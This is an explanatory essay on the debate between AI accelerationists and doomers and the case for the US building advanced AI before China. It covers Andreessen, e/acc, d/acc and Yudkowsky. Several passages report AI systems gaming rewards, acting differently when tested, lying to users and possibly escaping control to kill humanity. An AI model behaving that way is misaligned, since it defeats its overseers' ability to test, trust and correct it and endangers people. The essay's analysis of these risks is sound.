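# Accelerationists, doomers and the argument that America must build advanced AI before China

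## The two camps and the argument for building first

Accelerationists want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance as fast as possible because they expect its benefits to far outweigh its risks. Doomers think advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or a catastrophe on a similar scale. The two camps oppose each other on most policy questions, but people from both have gone on to build frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time). Their justifications overlap, since both argue that somebody will build advanced AI and that it had better be them. Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind as the other builder.

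"Doomer" is often a term of abuse. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, an essay on the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is subtitled "AI doomerism as fan fiction". Accelerationists, by contrast, named themselves. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, effective accelerationism (e/acc) took its name as a jab at effective altruism, a utilitarian movement that tries to do the most good, and e/acc counts the field of AI safety among its chief adversaries.

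### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though some definitions are stricter than others. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described it in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a study of US Senate hearings). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires more, namely that AGI equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and pursue complex goals by itself over long periods. A system could meet the first definition without meeting the second, so people who disagree about whether AGI is near may only be using different definitions.

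Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Many who expect AGI also expect superintelligence soon afterwards through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

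Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward is only a proxy, and capable systems often find ways to earn it that nobody wanted. It is also hard to infer a system's goals from good behaviour in training, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour there but different behaviour once the system is in use. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes act differently as a result, which makes a clean test result less reassuring. Misalignment does not require malice or even consciousness, just as someone who floods a valley for a hydroelectric dam need not hate the ants that live in it.

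A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. An ordinary lead, even a big one, leaves rivals time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the phrase "complete world domination" in 2014.

### Three questions behind two labels

People who argue about accelerationists and doomers tend to conflate three questions: how powerful AI will become, whether the result will be good or catastrophic, and whether anyone can stop it. Both labels describe an answer to the second question, but neither indicates whether a person thinks AI can be stopped.

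| Position | How powerful? | Good or catastrophic? | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Transformative, perhaps superintelligent | Good, by a wide margin | Views differ, but nobody should try |
| Doomer who wants AI stopped | Superintelligent | Probably catastrophic | Yes, in principle |
| Doomer who helps to build it | Superintelligent | Probably catastrophic, less so in careful hands | No |
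| "Normal technology" | Comparable to electricity or the internet | Mixed | There is no single thing to stop |

The people in the bottom row reject what the other three rows share. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI is a general-purpose technology whose effects will mostly follow the pattern of earlier ones. The journalist Derek Thompson contrasts their view with those of AI's "boosters and doomers." Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about how slowly people adopt tools that already exist. The publisher Tim O'Reilly relays one of Narayanan's examples, from around the release of GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI said that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying users had been using its more capable reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same lag even if AI begins to improve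 itself.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes most of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to six of the pair's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict speed limits on AI progress, and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The adoption figures don't settle the matter, because they show that ordinary users were slow to change their habits, while an intelligence explosion would need only a few companies to use AI for their own research.

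*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) offers a more radical rejection, arguing that AGI is impossible. It disputes the familiar argument that because brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems, a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. It also draws on recent audits of AI benchmarks to deny that rising scores show general ability. Bad benchmarks would weaken the evidence for progress, but they wouldn't show that AGI can't exist. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), however, anyone who is sure of AGI must assume that non-biological intelligence is feasible and that we could identify it, that history will go on working roughly as it has, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.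 Estimates of the date have since moved much closer.

Some accelerationists favor building advanced AI even though they think the risk is substantial. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Adam Kaufman pointed out that some people would gladly take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that does what we want, while others would refuse a 10% risk of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. Matthew Barnett, who counts himself on the accelerationist side, attributed much of his disagreement to values, because he gives great weight to the people who will die of old age if life-saving medicine arrives late. Logan Riggs calculated that, since about 1% of the world's people die each year, a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the chance of doom by at least one percentage point. This assumes that AGI would end those deaths and that only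 people now alive count. Riggs put the chance of doom at about 10% and was open to a slowdown on those terms. Michael Dickens replied that the calculation changes once future generations count too. A far smaller cut in the risk would then justify the wait.

The usual argument against stopping is that powerful AI is inevitable, whatever any one developer or country decides. Leach found this claim throughout six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years off, said he didn't think a proposed pause would happen. Leach notices a tension between two things industry witnesses wanted the senators to believe, that nobody can halt AI and that regulation could easily stifle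 it. The witnesses could reconcile the two by saying that regulation would only move the work elsewhere, but then they need a claim about what the people elsewhere will do.

The claim that AGI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. *Making AI Inevitable* concludes that if AGI does become unavoidable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Not everyone shares that belief. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the doomer and techno-optimist visions with that of DAIR, a research institute that wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and treats refusing a harmful system as a real option, even when engineers could build it.

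Some people accept the claim and still expect catastrophe. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) uses the phrase "doomer accelerationism" in describing people who, on a bad day, admit their plan won't work, can't think of anything else to do, and hope for the best.

### Another way to sort the experts

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, divides expert opinion into three doctrines by what people predict. The dominance doctrine is that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The extinction doctrine is that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and either die out or never recover its position. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all of them, but leave states and economies recognisable.

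Dominance and extinction thinkers agree about how powerful AI could become and how quickly. They also agree that an unaligned superintelligence would outmanoeuvre any attempt to contain it. They disagree about whether anyone will learn to control such a system before someone builds one. This distinction is more precise than "optimist" and "pessimist", and it explains why a person can move from one doctrine to the other without changing their mind about the technology.

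The doctrines don't match the popular labels well, though. Amadori and colleagues cite Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote accelerationism's best-known essays, under the replacement doctrine, alongside sceptics who think AI progress will be slow. And because the doctrines are predictions about what AI will do, they have no separate category for views on whether anyone can stop it, which is the question that divides the doomers.

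Several important people also fit more than one doctrine. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, appears as a source for both dominance and replacement, and in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of "p(doom)" figures, experts' estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe. Amodei's is 10–25%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's is 50%, Yudkowsky's is above 95% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's is zero. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since Amodei's range includes deliberate misuse, but his is still a high estimate from the head of a frontier AI company. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts who mainly hold the dominance doctrine see a significant chance of catastrophe. The argument for building first matters most for these people.

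### The argument in six premises

Laid out in full, it goes like this. "We" can be a company or a country.

1. AGI, or something more powerful, is feasible soon.
2. Whoever has it first gains a large advantage, perhaps a decisive one.
3. A rival is trying to build it and will not stop.
4. The rival's success would be much worse than ours.
5. Building faster improves our chance of being first.
6. The danger that racing adds is smaller than the danger it avoids.

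Therefore we should build it first.

Premises 1 to 4 correspond to four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find behind what they call AGI Racing. Premise 5 is implicit in their account of racing, in which an actor avoids any rule that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. Most of their objections are to premise 6, and these come up again with Aschenbrenner's 2024 call for a national superintelligence project.

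They first present the racers' case fairly. One argument for premise 6 is that slowing AI would also slow safety research, since researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as assistants. The prospect of an intelligence explosion supports premises 1 and 2. They then write the racers' view as a payoff table, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does (4 against 3 if the rival doesn't race, 2 against 0 if it does), so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3.

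Accelerationists hardly need the argument, because they expect enormous benefits and little danger and would build quickly even without rivals. They can easily accept premise 6, since they think racing adds almost no danger. For them, China is an extra reason to build quickly, and a useful one when arguing against regulators.

A doomer who builds AI needs all six premises to justify doing so, and needs premise 3 in its strong form. It must be true that no treaty, threat or example would stop the rival, not just that the rival is working on AI now.

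A doomer who wants AI stopped can accept premise 1 and still reject several of the others. If nobody can control a superintelligence, premise 4 looks much weaker, because an American one and a Chinese one would kill the same people. Premise 2 would also fail, at least if it means an advantage for some human being.

People who hold the normal-technology view deny the strong forms of premises 1 and 2. They can still want their country to compete in AI, as countries compete over cars or microchips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count that as AI Racing, because such competition has no finish line and a country that falls behind can recover.

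Someone who expects catastrophe can still accept the conclusion, because premise 6 is about added danger, however high the total may be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a game-theoretic version of this argument. Normally, a competitor who holds back has some protection if the leader blunders. When the leader's blunder would ruin everyone, holding back protects nobody, so the risk of ruin drops out of the comparison and competitors act on their fear of coming second. The result depends on the most extreme form of premise 2, in which the winner takes everything. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, expect officials to reason in much the same way. They write that a government might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind, and compare this reasoning to the Cold War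 slogan "Better dead than Red".

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Extinction counts as a loss of 100 and the rival's victory as a loss of 50. If the rival races and we hold back, there is a 40% chance of extinction, and the rival wins in 80% of the remaining cases, so the expected loss is 40 plus 24, or 64. If we race too, the chance of extinction rises to 45%, but the rival wins in only 30% of the remaining cases. The expected loss falls to about 53, which makes racing the better choice despite a nearly even chance of extinction.

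This answer is sensitive to the assumptions. With the same probabilities, holding back is the better choice for anyone who thinks extinction is more than about six times as bad as the rival's victory. Or suppose the rival races only because we do, so that our restraint would lower the chance of extinction to 10%. The expected loss from holding back would then be 46, even if the rival still got there first as often as before, and holding back would again be the better choice.

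The argument therefore depends on premise 3 more than the premise's plain wording suggests. A rival's haste doesn't establish the premise, nor does it show that hurrying is wise. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) pictures cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no opponent is certain to race no matter what, and that an American sprint for AGI could persuade China to begin its own. They take no position on whether to race against such an opponent if one existed.

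## Andreessen's 2023 essays and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and later Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. In June 2023 the firm published his 7,000-word reply to people who fear AI. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In October he published a manifesto about technology in general. It ends with a list of "patron saints", and the first two are pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism.

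### The June essay

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, describes AI as a computer program that people own and control. He expects it to give every child an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist a collaborator, and he attributes the alarm about it to moral panic. He compares the people calling for regulation to the coalition behind Prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society and "bootleggers" stood to profit from a ban. He thinks AI's bootleggers are chief executives who want regulators to keep out new competitors, and some researchers whose salaries depend on AI being seen as dangerous. He concedes that attacking motives isn't enough and discusses five risks.

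Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error. He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to over billions of years, whereas AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also calls the fear unscientific because nobody can say what would refute it, and compares the people who share it to an apocalypse cult.

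But the argument for catastrophe doesn't need AI to be alive. A chess program isn't alive, but it still captures its opponent's pieces. Misalignment can come from training alone, without any struggle for survival. In *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a writer at Point Nine, another venture capital firm, admires Andreessen but thinks his sentence about AI not being alive contains a record number of questionable assumptions. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay almost line by line, noticed that it describes AI as infinitely compassionate when it is teaching children but as mere code when it might do harm. Jacobs also doubted that people control AI as fully as Andreessen says, because chatbots have invented court rulings even though nobody designed them to.

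Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is fair, and doomers can meet part of it. Researchers can check whether AI systems earn rewards in ways nobody intended, or change their behaviour during tests, as Rendall and colleagues say frontier systems sometimes do. Such behaviour falls far short of proving that AI will cause extinction, but it is evidence against the view that AI is a tool that does only what its owner wants. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also a technological optimist, but in *Import AI 431* (2025) he takes nearly the opposite view to Andreessen's. He compares AI to a creature in a room that people would like to believe is a pile of clothes on a chair, and writes that anyone who refuses to believe in the creature is sure to lose.

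The second risk is that AI will damage society by producing hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen expects restrictions on such output to do more harm than the output itself, because once a system for restricting speech exists, governments and activists keep pushing to expand it. He calls this kind of control "AI alignment". Most researchers use that term for keeping an AI system's goals in line with what its makers intend, a problem that belongs under his first risk.

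Andreessen accuses pessimists about jobs of assuming that an economy has a fixed amount of work. In his account, machines raise productivity, prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and the firms that supply those things hire. Wages rise as well, since employers pay workers roughly what they add to output. He thinks that even if AI replaced all human labour, prices would drop to nearly zero and the cycle would start again. That last step doesn't follow, because new demand creates jobs for people only where they are still better or cheaper than machines.

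Andreessen is more persuasive on inequality. The owner of a technology usually makes the most money by selling it to everyone, as carmakers and phone companies did, and in 2023 people could already use very good chatbots for free. But cheap access to AI doesn't determine who will own the companies.

Andreessen accepts only the fifth of the five risks, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He rejects a ban on AI because its ingredients, "math and code", are everywhere, so enforcing a ban would take something like a world government watching every computer. He would rather prosecute crimes under existing law and use AI to defend against hackers, disease and terrorists.

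Andreessen then adds a risk of his own, which he considers the greatest, that "China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He says China's Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to export that system along with its phone networks, loans and apps. He proposes the strategy Ronald Reagan described for the Cold War, "We win, they lose." He argues that big companies and startups should build as fast as they can, that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, and that business, science and government should work together to make Western AI dominant everywhere, eventually including China.

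Andreessen therefore treats China both as a danger to guard against and as a reason to set the other dangers aside, because worrying about them would slow the West down. He knew how well this argument worked on officials. Mollman (2023) reported him saying that conversations about AI policy in Washington change once somebody brings up China.

### Whether delay costs lives

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argues that economic growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, and he considers free markets the best way to develop it. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create. Andreessen insists that his philosophy is neither utopian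 nor political. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagrees, and the manifesto's list of enemies, which includes statism, central planning and "tech ethics", seems clearly political.

Andreessen's boldest claim is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, because AI could prevent car crashes, pandemics and many other causes of death. He calls those deaths "a form of murder". His best historical example of harmful caution is nuclear power. In 1973 Richard Nixon called for 1,000 plants by the year 2000, and Andreessen blames the failure to build them on the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used. Caution about nuclear power may well have done more harm than good. But enough people would survive a reactor accident to design a better reactor, which might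 not be true of the AI catastrophe that doomers fear.

How well Andreessen's argument holds up depends on the chance that AI would kill everyone. Riggs's break-even figure is one percentage point of that risk for each year of delay. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that advanced AI would end those deaths at once, which is generous to Andreessen. If there is no chance of extinction, delay only adds deaths. If the chance is 10%, a delay of up to about ten years is worth it, provided that it removes the danger completely.

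Most delays would achieve less than that. If the chance of extinction is 20%, building now saves 80% of the people alive today, on average. About 3% of them would die during a three-year wait. If the wait cuts the risk to 15%, about 82% survive on average, so waiting is better. If it cuts the risk only to 19%, about 79% survive, so building now is better. The argument that delay forgoes cures can therefore hold even when the chance of extinction is high, but only if waiting would barely reduce that chance. Andreessen thinks there is no such risk, so he never tries to show this.

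Andreessen also can't easily limit the sum to people now alive, because he considers the planet badly underpopulated and looks forward to 50 billion people or more, some of them on other worlds. On the assumptions above, a year's delay would lead to about 80 million deaths, but it would be justified if it cut the risk of losing a world of 50 billion people by about a sixth of a percentage point. The word "murder" doesn't help his case either. If people who hold back a cure are responsible for the deaths they fail to prevent, then people who build something with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone are responsible for that too.

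A practical reply to Andreessen is that a government could slow the development of ever more powerful general-purpose AI and leave most medical AI alone. How many cures would be lost depends on how much medicine needs the most general systems, which nobody knows yet.

### Where e/acc came from

Effective accelerationism began among pseudonymous writers on Twitter, now X. Four of them published a newsletter in May 2022. That July, two of them, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, tried to derive the philosophy from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Later that month, he discussed the movement under his own name in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Guillaume Verdon*.

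The physics comes from Jeremy England's work on the origin of life. England's idea, dissipative adaptation, is that matter can rearrange itself to extract more energy from its surroundings. Beff Jezos and bayeslord infer from this that the universe favours whatever is best at capturing usable energy and turning it into entropy. Living things do this, and do more of it by multiplying, and intelligence helps them find more energy. The founders see companies and states as larger organisms made up of intelligent ones, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it steers resources towards the useful ones. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

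Even if every step of the argument about energy is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a tendency in nature isn't a reason to assist it. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gave the example of a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Thermodynamics also determines the direction of a process but not its speed, so it gives no reason to hurry.

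The founders' argument for markets can be made without the physics. They think planners rely on crude models of a society too complex to predict, and that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. Under competition, people try many things at once and keep what works. In support, they cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness improves faster when its members vary more.

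This argument is a reasonable objection to central planning, but it does little to answer worries about extinction. Selection improves the average by eliminating whatever does badly, which works only if failures stay small enough for the population to survive them. Competition among many AI companies would give the market variety, but if one company's failure could kill everyone, more variety would mean more chances of that failure.

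### Replacement, and the debt to Nick Land

Members of e/acc disagree about whether it would be bad if AI replaced humanity. The founders write that the movement has no special loyalty to biological life, and that some members, including Beff Jezos, consider themselves post-humanists. They think intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and point out that humans wouldn't exist if earlier species had managed to prevent their successors.

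Andreessen hopes for a larger human population rather than for successors to humanity. He calls the union of technology and markets perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and is sure that humans will always control their machines. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon, also hopes for a future that depends on humans surviving to benefit from it. He presents e/acc as an antidote to gloom and a possible source of a cultural and technological renaissance in the West.

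The post-humanist view also needs AI to have experiences, because even a post-humanist would consider a universe full of clever machines that feel nothing a loss. The founders answer that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. They don't explain why, and it isn't obvious how feeling would improve the chances of a system that can plan, trade and build without it.

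Both groups borrow from Nick Land, the British philosopher who described capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society. Andreessen credits him with the phrase "techno-capital machine", and a footnote in the 2022 notes acknowledges that Land had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. But Land never promised that the machine would benefit people, and his readers associate him with the disintegration of the human species. E/acc added the optimism and the appeal to Jeremy England's physics, and Andreessen's patriotism doesn't come from Land's account of capitalism either.

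### China and a creed that distrusts states

The China argument seems to conflict with accelerationist views on central planning. Andreessen believes that central planning is bound to fail, and the founders of e/acc think it would fail even with Chinese-style surveillance. If they are right, the Chinese Communist Party should be the rival least worth fearing. An accelerationist could answer that Chinese companies compete fiercely with one another, but that makes China look less like the single controlling mind in Andreessen's essay. An accelerationist could also answer that a planned economy can copy what a free one invents, but then American progress speeds up China's progress too.

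Andreessen also says that AI is like air and will be everywhere, but a few paragraphs later he wants the West to dominate it absolutely. These claims are consistent only if dominance means market share, with most of the world choosing American products. Market share is a reasonable national goal, but a country that loses it can win it back. That makes it a much weaker goal than a decisive strategic advantage, and too weak to justify a large risk of extinction.

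The role of government is less contradictory than it looks, since plenty of libertarians accept national defence as the state's job and the manifesto praises military strength in liberal democracies. Jacobs complains that Andreessen welcomes the government when it funds companies like those he invests in and objects when it regulates them. Loyalty to one country is a harder problem for the post-humanists. The founders imagine "network states" competing for members, and it's difficult to see why someone with no loyalty to the human species should feel much for a single country.

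### Buterin's alternative, and the replies to critics

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, offered a compromise in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Roberts (2023), writing in Fortune, presented the essay as a response to Andreessen and liked its empathy. Buterin (2023) shares much of Andreessen's faith in technology and the belief that delay can do great harm, but regards AI as different from other inventions. He proposes "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means developing some technologies ahead of others, so that protection is in place before the threat appears. Vaccines and secure software are obvious candidates because they protect many people and give nobody much power to attack.

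Buterin, quoted by Unchained, objects that too many of both camps' plans give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and trust it to behave well. His objection applies equally to a government that controls all advanced computing and a company that builds superintelligence first. Both camps praised the essay, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. In January 2025, Buterin restated the idea in much the same terms in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*.

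Andreessen also wanted AI for defence, but unlike Buterin, he wanted to speed up everything at once, which is safe only if defence keeps pace by itself. Defence may fall behind because an AI system can learn to manipulate people by trial and error. Teaching it to protect people from manipulation is harder, because somebody first has to define manipulation.

Buterin's history of technology has a similar weakness. He argues that each generation of technology tends to fix the problems of the last, as happened with smog and the ozone layer. Those problems built up over years and people survived to solve them, which might not happen with an escaped superintelligence. Defenders with weaker AI might still win if they had most of the world's computing power and if extra intelligence brought diminishing returns, but neither is certain. Some doomers therefore like d/acc but consider it insufficient,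 and want dangerous systems slowed as well.

The accelerationists' best reply to doomers is that stopping AI everywhere would require an authority strong enough to inspect and punish everyone, and that such an authority could be a catastrophe too. Verdon discussed the link between doomers and centralised power on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. Against Buterin, an accelerationist could add that planners are no better at picking defensive technologies than at picking anything else. The argument about power is strong against a world government but much weaker against a treaty that covers only the largest AI projects, which need enormous data centres and are far easier to find than "math and code".

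Andreessen has not always answered his critics with arguments. His manifesto says its opponents suffer from resentment and need rescuing from it. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded to the manifesto with counterarguments, Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter, according to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

### What accelerationists said in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen raised China near the end of his first essay, but two years later his firm's partners were raising it first. In April 2025 Anjney Midha, then a general partner there, said of the AI race, "We must win." Semafor (2025) reported that he wanted American companies to concentrate on growth instead of holding back over possible harmful uses. His model was WhatsApp, a Silicon Valley product that a billion Indians use. Here again, dominance means market share, which Midha thought the best product would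 win.

By October Midha was less confident. In Fortune's *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (2025), he described China's lead in open-source AI as a problem for the United States and its allies. Developers of open-source models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run or alter it. In 2023 Andreessen had defended such models mainly as a way to make AI available to everyone, including students all over the world, but now his firm was defending them as part of a national contest. Critics suspected that the contest also served other purposes, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects it with a campaign for lighter regulation and military contracts.

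Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, takes this furthest in a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (April 2026). He accuses the Biden administration of keeping AI models secret, as if they were the Manhattan Project, while China won over the world's programmers through DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. He claims that DeepSeek now runs inside every major American company and university laboratory, which must be an exaggeration. He also argues that the weights carry values, so whoever supplies them will influence the answers people get from billions of devices about Tiananmen Square or free speech.

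The firm still promotes the older creed. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode from the month the manifesto came out. But Horowitz's case for open models is a problem for anyone who wants America to build superintelligence first. He calls it a delusion that American laboratories could ever have kept their secrets from China. If he is right, China will soon learn how to reproduce any American breakthrough, and faster American progress will mostly mean that both countries reach superintelligence earlier.

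## Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe, and whether it can be stopped

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known doomer who wants AI stopped. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the book's thesis that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with techniques and knowledge anything like today's. Yudkowsky thinks we could survive creating something much smarter than ourselves, but that we would need new science to do it, and probably a kind of AI whose workings people can understand.

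### Why they expect everyone to die

The argument starts from how developers make AI. They use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights until the system's outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably read a goal off the weights or write one into them, and good behaviour in training doesn't show which goal a system has. The usual comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants. We inherited a liking for sugar and sex rather than the goal of leaving descendants, and people now use sweeteners and contraceptives. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, point out that companies can't stop today's models from lying to users or earning rewards by tricks. Those problems ought to be easier than giving a superintelligence the right goals.

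The next claim is that most goals conflict with human survival. A system whose goals had nothing to do with people would still need energy and raw materials, which help with almost any project, and would take them from a planet that people need too. People might also build a second superintelligence with different goals. Scher and colleagues therefore think a superintelligence might kill us deliberately, to prevent this, or as a side effect of pursuing its goals. In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would neither love you nor hate you, and "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". He doesn't expect it to stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them.

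Finally, a method for controlling superintelligence has to work on the first system that could kill everyone, because nobody would get a second try. Its designers can test it beforehand only on systems that couldn't. A weak system may obey because it has no better option, and the test won't show what it would do if it had one. Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that solving this problem could well take thirty years or more.

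His standard for success is low. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of his reasons for pessimism, he says he would accept an AGI that performs one decisive feat of engineering and has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in making extinction less than almost certain, and that anyone who managed this could probably reduce the chance to under 5% with slightly more effort.

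### Objections to his confidence

Extinction follows only if all three steps of the argument hold. Someone who gave each step an independent 80% chance of being true would put the chance of extinction at about 51%. They would have to give each step more than a 98% chance to reach 95%.

Quintin Pope disputed the first step before the book came out, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He thinks current methods may well work all the way up to AGI, in which case the alignment techniques designed for them would stay relevant. He also says capability improvements have usually combined well with those techniques. Yudkowsky answers such optimism in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, arguing that an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ in important ways from the AIs before it. He adds that nobody has to believe his detailed predictions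 to expect trouble on the first critical try. His answer is a good reason to worry, since Pope is extrapolating from systems that couldn't have taken over. But it doesn't justify near certainty, because Yudkowsky is predicting a break that nobody has yet observed.

Another common objection is that a superintelligence might go elsewhere and leave us alone. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that it would need to care about us only a tiny bit to spare us. But he thinks a little concern is as hard to create as complete concern, and compares it to a computer that usually runs DOS and occasionally runs Windows 11. The comparison is doubtful, because people hold many values at once and give some very little weight. Someone who wouldn't spend a penny to protect ants may still step around an anthill. An AI trained on human writing might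 pick up a similarly faint concern for people, although that wouldn't guarantee much concern for what they want.

OpenAI and Anthropic have hoped to use AI to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. They worry that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would already be dangerous. Researchers would also need to know that the AI was trying to help, or be able to get honest work out of one that wasn't.

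Most experts give lower estimates than Yudkowsky. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year. These estimates are three years old, and AI researchers have no record of successful predictions about extinction, so the estimates are better evidence of how much experts disagree than of how large the risk is.

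### From "Death with Dignity" to a worldwide halt

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but his despair was serious. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity.

He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds (the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction) earns one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. This gave people a reason to keep working even if nothing they did was likely to save anyone. He also warned them against betting everything on a desperate scheme just because they would be doomed if it failed. He thought such schemes usually do harm and take effort away from work that might help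 if the situation turned out better than expected. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, accepts his pessimism for the sake of argument but calls his slogan demotivating. Its alternative, "play to your outs", comes from card games, where a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game.

In 2022 Yudkowsky believed a version of the inevitability claim. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. By March 2023 he was proposing to stop everyone. An open letter had just asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and he wrote in TIME that he hadn't signed it because it asked for too little.

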